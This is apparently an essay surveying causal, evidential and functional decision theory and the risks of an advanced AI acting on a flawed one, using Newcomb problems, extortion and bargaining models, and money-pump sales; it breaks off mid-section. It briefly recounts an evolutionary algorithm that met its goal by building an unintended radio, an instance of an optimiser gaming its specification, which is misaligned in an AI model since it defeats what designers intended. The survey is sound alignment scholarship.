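# The stakes of an advanced AI acting on a flawed decision theory

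## What a decision theory is and where the rival theories disagree

A decision theory is a rule for determining which option an agent should choose, given what it believes is likely and which outcomes it prefers. The agent may be a person, a firm or a computer program. The leading theories all pick the same option in ordinary choices. They disagree when somebody else can predict what the agent will do, when a copy of the agent faces the same choice, or when one party can commit itself before the others act.

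People seldom meet an exact copy of themselves or a forecaster who is never wrong about them, but AI systems may well do so. As MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) point out in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, this is because other agents can duplicate or inspect a program's source code or a neural network's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour). So an old dispute among philosophers now has practical relevance. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, warned in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* that a superintelligent system could cause a catastrophe by making a bad decision at a critical moment. How large that danger is, and how much of it, if any, involves decision theory, remains in dispute.

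### Expected utility and three readings of "if"

Three theories dominate the discussion: causal decision theory (CDT), evidential decision theory (EDT) and functional decision theory (FDT). All three rank options by expected utility. Utility is a number for how much the agent values an outcome. To score an option, take each outcome it might lead to, multiply the utility of that outcome by its probability, and add up the products:

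EU(a) = Σ P(o if a) × U(o)

Here a is an option, o is a possible outcome, and U(o) is the utility of that outcome. P(o if a) is the agent's probability for o if it chooses a, and Σ means adding up over all outcomes. The agent chooses the option with the highest total, EU(a).

Schwarz, in the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, gives the example of a student who wonders whether to study for an exam. Passing is worth 5 to her if she has not studied and 1 if she has; failing is worth −2 if she has not studied and −8 if she has. She notices that she is better off not studying whether she passes or fails, and concludes that she need not study. She forgets that studying raises her chance of passing. If that chance is 90 per cent with study and 20 per cent without, studying has an expected value of 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 8 = 0.1, and not studying has an expected value of 0.2 × 5 − 0.8 × 2 =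 −0.6.

Nobody quarrels over that case, since studying is both a sign of passing and a cause of it. The quarrel starts when an act is a sign of something that it does not cause. Then it matters exactly what "if" means, and each theory has its own reading:

EDT: EU(a) = Σ P(o | a, x) × U(o)

CDT: EU(a) = Σ P(o | do(a), x) × U(o)

FDT: EU(a) = Σ P(o | do(F(x) = a)) × U(o)

The upright bar means "given", and x stands for whatever the agent has observed before it chooses.

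In the evidential formula, the agent treats its own act as evidence. It considers how likely each outcome is given that it does a, and it counts every correlation between the act and the outcome, whatever explains it.

The term do(a) in the causal formula comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. It represents an intervention that sets the act to a in one's picture of the world. The act's effects change with it, and everything else stays the same, including whatever led up to the act. Schwarz illustrates how this differs from evidential supposition with the German nuclear programme of the Second World War. Suppose that Germany did in fact have a nuclear weapon in 1944. Since it never used one, something must have prevented it, perhaps sabotage. Now suppose instead that history had gone differently and the programme had succeeded. Hitler would probably have used the weapon. Evidential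 agents suppose their acts in the first way and causal agents in the second.

Joyce (2009), in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, writes the causal formula in another form, Σ P(K) × u(a, K). Each K is a "dependency hypothesis", a complete account of how the things the agent cares about might depend on what it does, and u(a, K) is the utility of doing a if that account is true. The central feature of CDT is that the probabilities P(K) are the same for every act, so the agent gives no weight to any evidence its choice may provide about which K is true.

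FDT, which Yudkowsky and Soares set out in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), is the newest of the three. An agent following FDT considers what would change if its decision algorithm gave a different output for the same input. Its own act would change, but so would the act of any copy running the same algorithm and the forecast of anyone who had modelled the algorithm accurately. Yudkowsky and Soares compare two calculators that are both working out 6288 + 1048. Neither affects the other, but it makes no sense to imagine one correctly showing a different sum while the other still shows 7336. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that nobody has a general method for identifying this kind of dependence, so for now anyone applying FDT has to specify the dependencies themselves.

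The three formulas give the same number when everything that correlates with the act does so because the act causes it. A Newcomb-like problem is a choice in which something correlates with the act for another reason, and the formulas' results differ enough to change which act ranks highest.

### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the original version of Newcomb's problem in 1960. An agent stands before two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take box B alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor has already forecast the agent's choice, and it put the million in box B if and only if it expected the agent to take box B alone. We assume that the predictor is never wrong and measure utility in dollars.

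An evidential agent takes one box. It values one-boxing at $1,000,000, because box B is certainly full given that it one-boxes, and two-boxing at $1,000, because box B is certainly empty given that it two-boxes.

A causal agent reasons that its choice can't change whether the money is already in box B. Let q be its probability that the box is full. One-boxing has an expected payoff of q × $1,000,000. Two-boxing has an expected payoff of q × $1,001,000 + (1 − q) × $1,000, which simplifies to q × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Two-boxing is therefore worth $1,000 more whatever q is, so the agent takes both boxes. The predictor has predicted this and left box B empty, so the agent gets only $1,000. A causal agent that understands its own reasoning will set q close to zero and expect this result, but still hold that one-boxing would have left it with nothing.

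The functional agent considers what follows from each output its algorithm could give. If the algorithm outputs "one box", the predictor's model of it gave the same output, so box B is full and the agent gets $1,000,000. If the algorithm outputs "two boxes", the agent gets $1,000. The agent therefore takes one box, though it doesn't believe that signals travel back in time.

One-boxers argue from the results, since they leave as millionaires and two-boxers do not. Two-boxers have good replies. Schwarz asks the reader to imagine a trusted friend who has seen inside box B and can signal which choice would pay better. The friend will signal "both" whether the box is empty or full, so the agent already knows the advice and may as well follow it without waiting for the signal. Two-boxers also reply that the one-boxers' wealth doesn't show that one-boxing is the better choice, just as the wealth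 of people who fly business class doesn't show that buying the ticket makes anyone rich. On this view, one-boxers could choose between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000 and took the smaller sum.

I doubt that either argument could move the other side, since each builds in its own reading of "if".

Yudkowsky and Soares observe that each method of imagining alternatives has its own sense in which one act beats another "whatever happens". MacAskill (2019) makes a similar point against them in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, arguing that followers of each theory can claim that theirs earns the most expected utility, because the theories define expected utility differently. Philosophers have argued over the problem for more than fifty years without reaching a consensus.

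### A prisoner's dilemma against a copy

In a prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, each player receives $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector receives $1,001,000 and the cooperator receives nothing. In one variant, the players are exact copies in separate rooms, and each knows that the other reasons in the same way.

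Let p be the causal agent's probability that its copy cooperates. Cooperating has an expected payoff of p × $1,000,000. Defecting has an expected payoff of p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000, which simplifies to p × $1,000,000 + $1,000. That is $1,000 more whatever p is, so the causal agent defects. Its copy does the same, and each receives $1,000. The sums are the same as in Newcomb's problem, with the copy in place of the predictor, and the philosopher David Lewis pointed out in 1979 that the two problems share a structure. An evidential agent takes its own cooperation as proof that the copy cooperates, so it compares $1,000,000 for cooperating with $1,000 for defecting, and cooperates. A functional agent also cooperates, because it treats both acts as outputs of one algorithm.

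MacDermott and colleagues trace the split between CDT and FDT in this case to two ideas of what it means to intervene on a program. CDT uses a physical intervention, which changes what the source code compiles into on one machine and leaves the other machine alone. FDT uses a logical intervention, which changes what the code compiles into wherever it runs and so changes both players at once.

EDT and FDT agree in both problems but disagree in the smoking lesion problem, where smoking does not cause cancer but a gene causes both cancer and the desire to smoke. In Schwarz's version, smoking adds 1 to the agent's utility and cancer subtracts 10, and the probability of cancer is 80 per cent given smoking and 20 per cent given abstinence. EDT scores smoking at −7 and abstaining at −2, so an evidential agent gives up a harmless pleasure because smoking would be evidence of cancer. Causal and functional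 agents smoke, because whether they have the gene does not depend on their act or their decision algorithm. Defenders of EDT reply that a real agent would feel the desire to smoke, and that acting on this desire gives no further evidence of cancer beyond the desire itself.

*When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) tests whether one-boxing is as mistaken as abstaining from harmless cigarettes by comparing four cases in order: a lesion that affects desires, a lesion that affects the agent's decision rule, a Newcomb problem with a single prediction for all participants, and the standard Newcomb problem. Anyone who smokes in the first case and one-boxes in the last has to say where in the series the causal verdict stops being right. Functional theorists answer that it stops where something in the world starts to model the agent's algorithm, though MacAskill doubts that there is a sharp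 line. They can also point out, as Yudkowsky and Soares do, that even a causal agent treats the first and last cases differently. It would accept an offer to bind itself to one-boxing before the predictor makes its forecast, but would refuse an offer to bind itself never to smoke.

### Updatelessness

The evidential and causal formulas condition on the observation x, so the agent treats what it has seen as settled when it scores its options. In the FDT formula, x is only the input to the algorithm. This difference matters in a version of Newcomb's problem where both boxes are transparent. The predictor has put $1,000,000 in box B if and only if it predicted that the agent, on seeing two full boxes, would leave the $1,000 behind. The agent sees that both boxes are full.

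If a causal agent saw that both boxes were full, it would compare $1,001,000 with $1,000,000 and take both. So would an evidential agent, because its choice is no longer evidence about the contents of a box it can see into. A perfect predictor foresees this and leaves box B empty, so each agent gets $1,000.

An updateless agent compares policies, which are plans that assign an act to everything it might see, and scores them using the probabilities it had before it looked. The policy "Leave the $1,000 if both boxes are full" is worth $1,000,000, while "Take both boxes whatever I see" is worth $1,000. The agent follows the better policy even when it sees that both boxes are full and could take the extra $1,000. If the predictor is right only 99 per cent of the time, the policies are worth roughly $990,000 and $11,000. MacDermott and colleagues note that causal and evidential agents would both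 accept a binding commitment to the better policy if someone offered it before the predictor acted. An updateless agent follows that policy without needing the commitment.

An updateless agent still uses what it learns. MacAskill objects that an agent who once expected to prefer avocado sandwiches, and has since learned that it prefers hummus, would still choose avocado if it went by its earlier probabilities. In the discussion below MacAskill's essay, Abram Demski, a researcher in the same tradition as Yudkowsky and Soares, points out that the agent can adopt the policy "choose whichever you turn out to like", which beats "choose avocado regardless" by those same earlier probabilities. In nearly all cases, an updateless agent responds to evidence just as other agents do. The exceptions are cases where its response to an observation affects whether it makes that observation.

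MacDermott and colleagues call an agent "updateful" if it conditions on what it has seen. Each of the three readings of "if" can go with an updateful or an updateless agent, so they distinguish six theories. Plain EDT and CDT are updateful, and plain FDT is updateless.

| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes | Dilemma against a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | two boxes | two boxes | defect |
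| EDT | one box | two boxes | cooperate |
| FDT | one box | one box | cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | one box | one box | defect |
| Updateless EDT | one box | one box | cooperate |
| Updateful FDT | one box | two boxes | cooperate |

An agent that follows updateless CDT chooses its policy by the policy's physical effects. It one-boxes in Newcomb's problem because its policy affects the predictor's forecast, but it defects against a copy of itself in the prisoner's dilemma because its policy doesn't affect the copy's. A machine could therefore reason causally throughout and still do well against predictors, as long as it chose policies rather than single acts.

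### Standards and procedures

Each formula can serve as a standard for whether an act was right or as a procedure for a machine to carry out. MacAskill explains the difference with chess. Checkmate determines who has won, but a player who thinks only about checkmate will play badly and would do better to follow rules of thumb, such as keeping the queen back early on. Academic philosophers mostly mean the standard, but Garfinkel (2019), in *Realism and Rationality*, complains that writers in the online rationalist community, the audience for much of the work on FDT, switch between the two senses.

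A causal theorist can thus hold that two-boxing is the right act and still decline to build a machine that two-boxes, because building a machine is an act with its own effects. If the predictor will examine the finished program, the program causes the forecast, so by the causal standard the programmer should make it one-box. Soares and Fallenstein show how much the right choice depends on timing in the prisoner's dilemma. A programmer who can alter one of two copies after the copying does best to make it defect, but one who is still writing the algorithm that both copies will run should make it cooperate. MacAskill would extend the causal standard to everything one can evaluate, so that defecting may be the right act even though the right sort of agent to be is one that cooperates. Yudkowsky and Soares find this unsatisfying and reserve the word "rational" for procedures that an agent should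 use according to the best theory.

The consequences of building an AI depend on the procedure it uses to make decisions, which need not be any of the formulas above. MacAskill says he uses none of them himself, since weighing every possible act against every state of the world would take years. He expects the best procedure for a machine to be messier than CDT, EDT or FDT and to depend on its computing resources and its surroundings. Some older AI systems had a causal rule built in, in the form of "decision networks". Developers of present-day language models write no such rule. They adjust a network's weights until its outputs score well in training, and the resulting system may follow no explicit theory. Its choices could fit CDT in one problem, EDT in the next and no particular theory in a third. Calling such a system a causal agent describes a pattern in its choices, and the pattern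 may not hold in unfamiliar situations.

### What "flawed" can mean

Every theory described here has critics who think it flawed, but they don't all mean the same thing by that. Sometimes they mean that a procedure fails by its own standard. Yudkowsky and Soares say CDT fails in this way, because a causal agent that could rewrite itself would expect good effects from giving up CDT in future problems, and so would give it up. Some causal theorists, including Joyce, accept this result and see nothing irrational in it.

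More often the complaint is that a procedure does predictably worse than an available alternative, as when one agent leaves with $1,000 and another with $1,000,000. The case for FDT relies on this kind of complaint. In the critical essay *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz says that FDT's defenders judge how rational a pattern of behaviour is by how good it is for the agent. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, finds that authors often claim that one theory outperforms another without defining good performance. He proposes imagining that someone enforces a theory across a whole population, and then asking how its members fare. The answer still depends on the world they live in. MacAskill notes that in a world that burned followers of FDT at the stake, any other theory would be better to have. Yudkowsky and Soares limit their claim to "fair" problems,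 where the outcome depends on what the agent does and not on how it came to do it, and admit that they cannot yet define fairness precisely. For an AI, the standard can be more practical, comparing the system with others its developers could have built, in the situations it is likely to meet.

Finally, a procedure may be flawed in the sense that its users would reject it on reflection. Soares and Fallenstein have this sense in mind when they write of decisions that are poor "by human standards". Schwarz gives a possible example, in which the predictor in Newcomb's problem threatens to reveal what is in the opaque box unless the agent pays £100,000 before choosing. An evidential agent pays, because it would take both boxes if it saw the contents, and taking both boxes is a sign that the opaque box is empty. Many people would not want a machine to handle their money that way, even if they could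 find no error in its arithmetic.

A powerful AI that acted on a procedure with any of these flaws could cause several kinds of harm. An AI that others expect to give in to threats would attract extortion. An AI whose choices are predictable could repeatedly lose resources to those who predict them. Two AIs that make incompatible demands, or that defect when both could gain by cooperating, could fail to reach a bargain and end up in a conflict neither wanted. An AI that would break a promise as soon as keeping it was no longer in its interest could not make promises that others believe, even when both sides would benefit from them. An AI that can rewrite itself could permanently replace its decision procedure with a worse one.

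## The case that a causal agent would lose to threats and first moves

The most alarmed view of these harms comes from the Singularity Institute, a research group that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded and that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). On this view, a machine that reasoned causally would give in to almost any extorter and accept almost any bargain, however lopsided, as long as the other side had settled on its policy first. Yudkowsky also doubts that such a machine would fully fix this flaw by rewriting its own code.

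### Why the Singularity Institute studied decision theory

The institute expected that an AI able to improve its own design would do so repeatedly, until it far exceeded human intelligence. Its designers would need assurance that its goals would survive each rewriting. Edge's short biographical note, *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky*, describes his main concern as the obstacles to safe AI, such as the lack of a "reflective decision theory" for agents that rewrite their source code while keeping stable preferences. CDT looked like a poor foundation for this. In *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010), Yudkowsky presented a forerunner of FDT and argued that causal and evidential agents would choose to imitate a timeless agent on a large class of problems if they could.

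The Singularity Institute's *Strategic Plan* (2011) lists that work among its foundational publications on AI risk and "Friendly AI", the institute's name for superhuman AI with beneficial goals. The institute planned to invite four to eight more researchers in AI, decision theory and related fields even if donations did not grow. Muehlhauser's *So You Want to Save the World*, a list of open problems from the same period, includes two questions about decision theory under safe AI architectures. One is how an agent can know that radically changing its own decision mechanism won't lower its expected utility. The other is how to fix the bugs in timeless decision theory. One such bug lets an agent reason that it always takes the larger sum, so if it takes $5 instead of $10, then $5 must be more than $10.

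Wei Dai, who devised updateless decision theory, recalls the original worry as being that an AI with a bad decision theory might give in to threats from agents it had no causal contact with, lose races to commit first, or fail to cooperate with other AIs. Yudkowsky wrote in 2012 that he distrusted any plan that relied on a sufficiently intelligent AI to work out the right theory for itself. He argued that designers who don't know how to answer a philosophical question can't know that their program will compute the right answer.

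Testing would not settle the matter either, according to Soares and Fallenstein. They cite an experiment in which an evolutionary algorithm was supposed to design an oscillating circuit, but instead turned the tracks on its motherboard into a makeshift radio that amplified oscillating signals from nearby computers. A simulation of the circuit board would not have revealed this solution. A superhuman system would likewise face situations its programmers had not imagined, so the programmers would need to understand why its decision procedure could be expected to choose well in those situations. Their research agenda, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, therefore places decision theory under "highly reliable agent designs".

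Rob Bensinger of MIRI later gave a different account of the motive. He was troubled that CDT and EDT both produce strange and inconsistent recommendations in some problems, which suggested that nobody yet understood what good decision-making is. He denied that the main worry was that somebody would believe in CDT and build it into an AI. He compared AI developers to people who build a probabilistic reasoner by trial and error without knowing any probability theory. They might succeed, but they could not predict which designs would be safe or find the root cause of a failure.

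Bensinger's motive could be sound even if no AI ever followed CDT or met an extorter, and it doesn't indicate how much harm a causal AI would suffer. Any estimate of that harm has to come from the older, more specific argument, which Yudkowsky has continued to defend.

### The Ultimatum Game

Yudkowsky's main example is the Ultimatum Game, a standard experiment in economics. One player, the Proposer, suggests how to split $10. The other, the Responder, can accept, and each gets the proposed share, or refuse, and both get nothing. They play only once.

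The game models any bargain in which neither side can go elsewhere. Arbital's *Ultimatum Game*, an article on a reference site to which Yudkowsky contributed, gives the example of a used car that is worth $5,000 to the only seller in town and $8,000 to the only buyer. The sale creates $3,000 of value, and the price determines how the two split it. A buyer who refuses to pay more than $5,300 is offering the seller $300 of that value, which is equivalent to offering $1 out of $10 in the game.

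Suppose first that the players can split the money only in whole dollars, and that a causal Responder receives an offer of $1. Accepting brings $1 and refusing brings nothing. The Proposer has already made the offer, and refusing it can't cause a better one, so the Responder accepts. An evidential Responder accepts too, for the same reason that it takes both boxes when they are transparent. A Proposer who can predict either of them offers $1 and keeps $9.

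Now suppose a causal agent makes the offer to an updateless logical agent, where "logical" means that it follows FDT or a related theory. The Proposer can work out how the Responder would answer every possible offer, so the Responder compares policies of the form "refuse anything below t". Against such a policy, the Proposer does best by offering exactly t, provided that this leaves something for itself. The Responder therefore picks the highest t that still gives the Proposer a reason to deal, which is $9. The Proposer offers $9 because it will get $1 if it does and nothing if it offers less.

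If the players can divide the money down to the cent, the same reasoning gives t = $9.99, and the causal agent keeps one cent. Yudkowsky uses this figure when he argues that a logical agent could take nearly all the gains from trade with a causal one. The causal agent loses in both roles because it treats the other side's policy as fixed and chooses the best response to it. Physically moving first in the second game doesn't help, because its offer is still a response to a policy it can't change.

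The extreme split depends on the Proposer being almost certain about its opponent. Suppose it gives probability s to facing a Responder that refuses anything below $9, and otherwise expects one that accepts $1. Offering $9 leaves the Proposer with $1, while offering $1 leaves it with $9 × (1 − s) on average. The generous offer is better only if s is above 8/9, or about 89 per cent. In the one-cent version, s has to be above 99.9 per cent. If the Responder that holds out insists on only $5, offering $5 is better once s is above 4/9, or about 44 per cent. A logical agent that is unsure whether others recognise it as one therefore has reason to ask for less.

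It would also ask for less from another logical agent. According to Arbital, nobody has derived a solution for that case, but Yudkowsky has informally proposed one. A Responder who thinks $5 is fair should sometimes accept a lower offer, but with a low enough probability that the Proposer gains nothing by making it. An offer of $4 might have an 83 per cent chance of acceptance. The Proposer would then expect 0.83 × $6 = $4.98, slightly less than the $5 it would get from a fair split. The logical agent would therefore demand $9.99 only from opponents known to give in. Two parties that both refuse to give in face a different problem, which changing one party's decision theory may not solve.

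Human players, unlike the causal Responder, often reject low offers. In results cited by Arbital, they accepted 96 per cent of $5 offers, 79 per cent of $4 offers, 45 per cent of $3 offers and 20 per cent of $1 offers. At those rates, a Proposer would have earned $1.80 on average by offering $1 and $4.80 by offering $5. People accept $2 much more readily when they know that the experimenter has barred the Proposer from offering more, so they seem to be reacting to the Proposer's choice as well as to the sum. Arbital takes this as a sign that people reason somewhat like logical agents. It could equally be a habit formed in a world where people meet again and reputations spread, and Arbital acknowledges that human players lack the knowledge of each other's reasoning that its argument assumes.

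Yudkowsky thinks developers could plausibly get away with a causal agent for a limited task, if it considered only a narrow range of nearby and likely events, was not generally superintelligent and could not freely modify itself. Michael Cohen, who says he shares MIRI's outlook on nearly everything else, put the chance of a good outcome from a superintelligent causal agent with the right goals above 99 per cent. He argued that such an agent, if it was the first of its kind, would gain so large a lead that no rival able to exploit it would ever exist. Cohen's reply doesn't fault the bargaining argument, but it shows that the argument requires a second party that can predict the AI and hold out against it.

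### Schelling and the older theory of commitment

The advantage of being unable to give way was well known before anyone applied it to AI. The economist Thomas Schelling analysed it in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, and the seller would accept $16,000. The buyer says he will pay no more than $16,000, but the seller has no reason to believe him. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, agreeing to forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. At any higher price he would be better off walking away. Once the seller has seen the bet, he knows he must either accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

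CDT recommends the bet because making it has good effects for the buyer. But the buyer must think of it in time, find somebody to enforce it and make sure the seller knows about it. If the seller makes a similar bet first, the buyer has to give way.

An updateless agent doesn't need such a bet, but others still need some way to learn its policy. Much of the disagreement between the alarmed view and its critics is therefore about how often a causal agent would lack the time or means to bind itself.

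Threats work in a similar way, but the person making a threat would usually rather not carry it out. Ellsberg models this as a game in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (1968), a lecture he first gave in 1959. The victim can resist or comply, and the threatener can then accept the result or punish. Punishing leaves the threatener worse off, so the threat is always somewhat implausible. To overcome this, Ellsberg says, the threatener can bind himself irrevocably, put up a forfeit as Schelling's buyer does, leave the victim unsure of what would be rational, or appear to be irrational. The lecture notes *Credible Commitments* point out that threats have an advantage over promises, because a threat that works never has to be carried out, whereas a promise that works has to be kept at some loss to its maker.

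### A model of extortion

These considerations fit into a simple model. An extorter demands a payment of 10 and threatens a harm of 100 if the victim refuses. Carrying out the threat would cost the extorter 5. Let r be the probability that the victim refuses, and assume that the extorter then always carries out the threat. On average, making the threat earns the extorter

(1 − r) × 10 − r × 5 = 10 − 15r

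This is positive as long as r is below 10/(10 + 5), or two thirds. The harm of 100 does not appear in the sum and matters to the extorter only because it makes the victim less likely to refuse.

The threat already exists when the victim chooses. Let q be the victim's probability that the extorter will carry it out. The victim loses 10 by paying and 100 × q on average by refusing, so a causal victim pays whenever q is above one in ten. If the extorter has bound itself to carry out the threat, q is 1 and the victim must choose between losing 10 and losing 100. The victim may wish it were known for refusing, but refusing now can't undo the threat. An extorter who foresees this sets r at zero and gains 10 every time.

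However, a causal victim does not pay every extorter. An extorter that carries out its threat loses 5 and gains nothing, so a causal extorter that is free to back down would do so, and a causal victim who knew this would refuse to pay. The danger comes from extorters that can commit themselves to carrying out the threat, which may be easier for a program that others can inspect than for a person.

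Suppose instead that the victim is known to refuse every time. Then r is 1, and the extorter would lose 5 on average by making the threat. An extorter that knows this and cares only about its own payoff leaves the victim alone, and the victim loses nothing. Refusing 70 per cent of the time would also be enough to deter such an extorter, because it would lose an average of 0.5 per threat.

Soares and Fallenstein give a more detailed case of the same kind, which they call Counterfactual Blackmail. An AI has grown rich by trading on the stock market. A researcher obtains its source code and can predict perfectly how it will respond. He has written a virus that would crash the market and cost him and the AI at least $150 million each. Once he deploys it, only a $100 million payment from the AI within a day can stop it. The researcher is risk-averse and will deploy the virus only if he is quite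 sure that the AI will pay. Once the virus is out, a causal AI compares losing $100 million with losing at least $150 million, and pays. The researcher deployed the virus because he knew the AI would do this.

In that story the extorter would suffer far more from his own threat than the extorter in the first model. The same formula puts his break-even point at 100/(100 + 150), so a 40 per cent chance that the AI would refuse would deter him even if he were not averse to risk. As in Newcomb's problem, a causal AI would pay for a chance to bind itself beforehand, and an updateless causal agent would refuse the demand without binding itself. Neither remedy works if the researcher bases his prediction on a copy of the code from before the AI adopted the policy, because the policy cannot causally influence that prediction.

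A logical agent might also be the one making the threats. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Economists* adds a third option to the prisoner's dilemma, "Nuke", which costs both players $100 if either chooses it. A causal agent moves first, and a logical agent sees that move before replying. The logical agent's policy is to defect if the causal agent cooperates and to choose Nuke otherwise. The causal agent foresees this and cooperates, so it gets nothing, though even mutual defection would have given it $1. According to the article, an opponent clever enough to model the logical agent's choice of policy could extort it in turn, at least as theorists have written the formulas so far. Nobody has yet derived a general rule under which agents make mutually beneficial trades but ignore threats.

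### When refusal stops paying

A policy of refusing to pay protects an agent only from extorters who take the policy into account. Some may not know about it, some may have committed to threatening everybody, and some may enjoy doing harm. Suppose that every extorter threatens known payers, and that a share f of extorters would also threaten a known refuser and carry out the threat. A payer loses 10 each time it meets an extorter. A refuser loses 100 if the threat is carried out, for an average loss of 100 × f per extorter. Refusing is therefore better only if f is below one in ten.

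Refusal is the better policy only if f, the fraction of extorters who ignore it, is smaller than the payment divided by the harm, so refusing becomes riskier as the threatened harm grows. If the extorter demanded the same payment of 10 but threatened a harm of 10,000, refusal would be better only if fewer than one extorter in a thousand ignored it. In Counterfactual Blackmail, where the demand is large compared with the harm, refusal would still be better if just under two thirds of extorters ignored it. An AI that cared about human lives might face many threats in which somebody demands a modest payment to call off a disaster.

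Refusers also need to be recognisable. A discussion in *Blackmail, continued* describes ten updateless agents, who refuse to pay, living among a thousand causal agents, who pay. Using the first model's numbers, an extorter who can't tell them apart meets a refusal about 1 per cent of the time and earns 9.85 per threat on average. It therefore threatens everybody, and each refuser suffers the harm of 100 while each causal agent loses only 10. If the extorter can't tell the two groups apart, refusers deter threats only when they make up more than two thirds of the population, which here would take more than two thousand of them.

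The number of refusers matters less if they can show that they are refusers. But a clear signal to the extorters is not enough. One participant in the same discussion observes that payers who see an extorter spare refusers might conclude that they could also get away with refusing. The extorter has to convince payers that it can tell them apart from refusers.

An agent could try to get the best of both policies by paying only those extorters who would have threatened it regardless of its policy. But extorters would then gain by becoming impossible to deter, or by appearing to be. *The Commitment Races problem* describes agents that choose by consequences as "cravenly submissive" to the commitments they have learned about, which gives each side a reason to commit before it learns much.

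### Reputation and repeated dealings

Causal theorists can reply that the model assumes a single encounter, while most agents expect more than one. If future extorters will hear that the victim refused, refusing has a causal effect on whether they make threats, and CDT counts that effect. *Factors of extortion scenarios* also notes that in practice the signal sent to others can matter, along with the stakes between the two parties.

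In the model, when the extorter is sure to carry out the threat, refusing leaves the victim 90 worse off than paying. Each later demand prevented saves the victim 10. If one public refusal ended all later demands, a causal victim would refuse whenever it expected more than nine of them. If the refusal prevented only half, the victim would have to expect more than eighteen. An AI that runs as thousands of identical copies could have an especially strong reason to refuse, provided that each copy cares how the others fare, because extorters would learn from one refusal what to expect from all of them.

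This reply applies to much of ordinary life, and may explain why causal reasoners who deal with each other regularly are not constantly paying blackmail. It is weaker when the agents know which encounter will be their last. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Computer Scientists* describes two causal agents who will play the prisoner's dilemma exactly a hundred times. In the last round, cooperating cannot improve any later round, so both defect. Each knows this in the ninety-ninth round and so has nothing to gain by cooperating then either, and the same argument applies to every earlier round. A causal victim who knew which threat would be the last would give in to it, and by the same reasoning would give in to all the earlier ones. Real agents seldom know when the last round will come, and even a small doubt about how the other side reasons can make this argument fail.

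Reputation also doesn't protect against a threat that nobody else will hear about, or one so large that later dealings can't make up for it. If the threatened harm is 10,000, a causal victim would refuse only if it expected its refusal to prevent more than 999 later demands. The person deciding may not be around for those demands. Arbital's article for economists gives the example of a central bank that wants markets to believe it will never rescue a reckless bank. When a crisis comes, a rescue looks far more convenient than a collapse. The rescue will lead people to expect more of them, but the director who approves it may have retired by then.

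Repeated dealings can even give a committed opponent more leverage. In another of that article's examples, each round of a prisoner's dilemma pays both players $2 if they cooperate and $1 if they defect, while a lone defector gets $3 and the other player nothing. The players don't know when the game will end. A logical agent announces that it will cooperate in two rounds out of three as long as the causal agent always cooperates, and that it will defect forever after a single defection. The causal agent gets $4 every three rounds if it accepts and $3 if it resists, so it accepts. The logical agent then gets $7, compared with the $6 each would get from full cooperation. A causal agent able to commit first could have imposed the same terms.

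Arbital argues that an agent should want a reputation for following a general rule that refuses threats, and that such a rule deserves to be called rational. Schwarz takes the more usual view in *On Functional Decision Theory*, where a blackmail victim would be better off if others believed him to be irrational. Either description could fit an AI that refuses to pay. Both sides would expect a causal AI to pay if it faced a single, secret or overwhelming threat, had not bound itself beforehand, and believed that the extorter would carry out the threat.

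## How a predictor can profit from a causal agent

A victim of extortion pays to avoid something worse. It would count more heavily against CDT if a causal agent gave money away in a deal it was free to refuse. This doesn't happen in Newcomb's problem, because a two-boxer still gains $1,000, and a causal agent that expects box B to be empty would never pay more than that to take part. In *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) devised a sale in which the agent does give money away. They point out that people who never expect to face Newcomb's problem can ignore it, but somebody has a reason to set up a scheme that earns money.

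### The two-box sale

A seller offers two boxes, B1 and B2, at $1 each. The buyer may buy one or neither. The day before, the seller predicted what the buyer would do and put $3 in each box she expected it not to buy, so both boxes contain money if she expected it to buy neither. Both parties know the rules and believe that her predictions are right 75 per cent of the time. The buyer cares only about its average winnings and cannot choose at random.

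Let p1, p2 and p0 be the buyer's probabilities that the seller predicted B1, B2 and no purchase. They add up to 1, and they fix the chance that each box is full:

P(money in B1) = p2 + p0

P(money in B2) = p1 + p0

The two chances add up to 1 + p0, which is at least 1, so they can't both be below one half. Whatever the buyer believes about the prediction, it must give at least one box an even or better chance of holding $3. That box is worth at least $1.50 to it, which is $0.50 more than the price. Buying can't change yesterday's prediction, so a causal buyer uses these probabilities as they stand and buys.

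The seller, however, expects to gain $0.25 from the buyer on each $1 sale. The box the buyer picks holds money only if the seller predicted wrongly, so she pays out 0.25 × $3 = $0.75 on average. Once the causal buyer has paid, it agrees with her figure, because its purchase is then part of its evidence about the prediction. Evidential and functional buyers take this into account before paying, so they decline.

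The argument still works if the seller fills only one box when she expects no purchase. In the version in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024), she then puts $3 in one box at random. The two boxes' chances of containing the money add up to exactly 1, so at least one box still looks worth $1.50 or more.

### The opt-out fee

The $0.25 is an average, and CDT and EDT disagree about how to calculate averages. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore added an earlier choice that makes the loss certain. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and offers the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday, she offers to cancel the sale for $0.20. The buyer knows all this, but it can't commit on Monday to what it will do on Tuesday.

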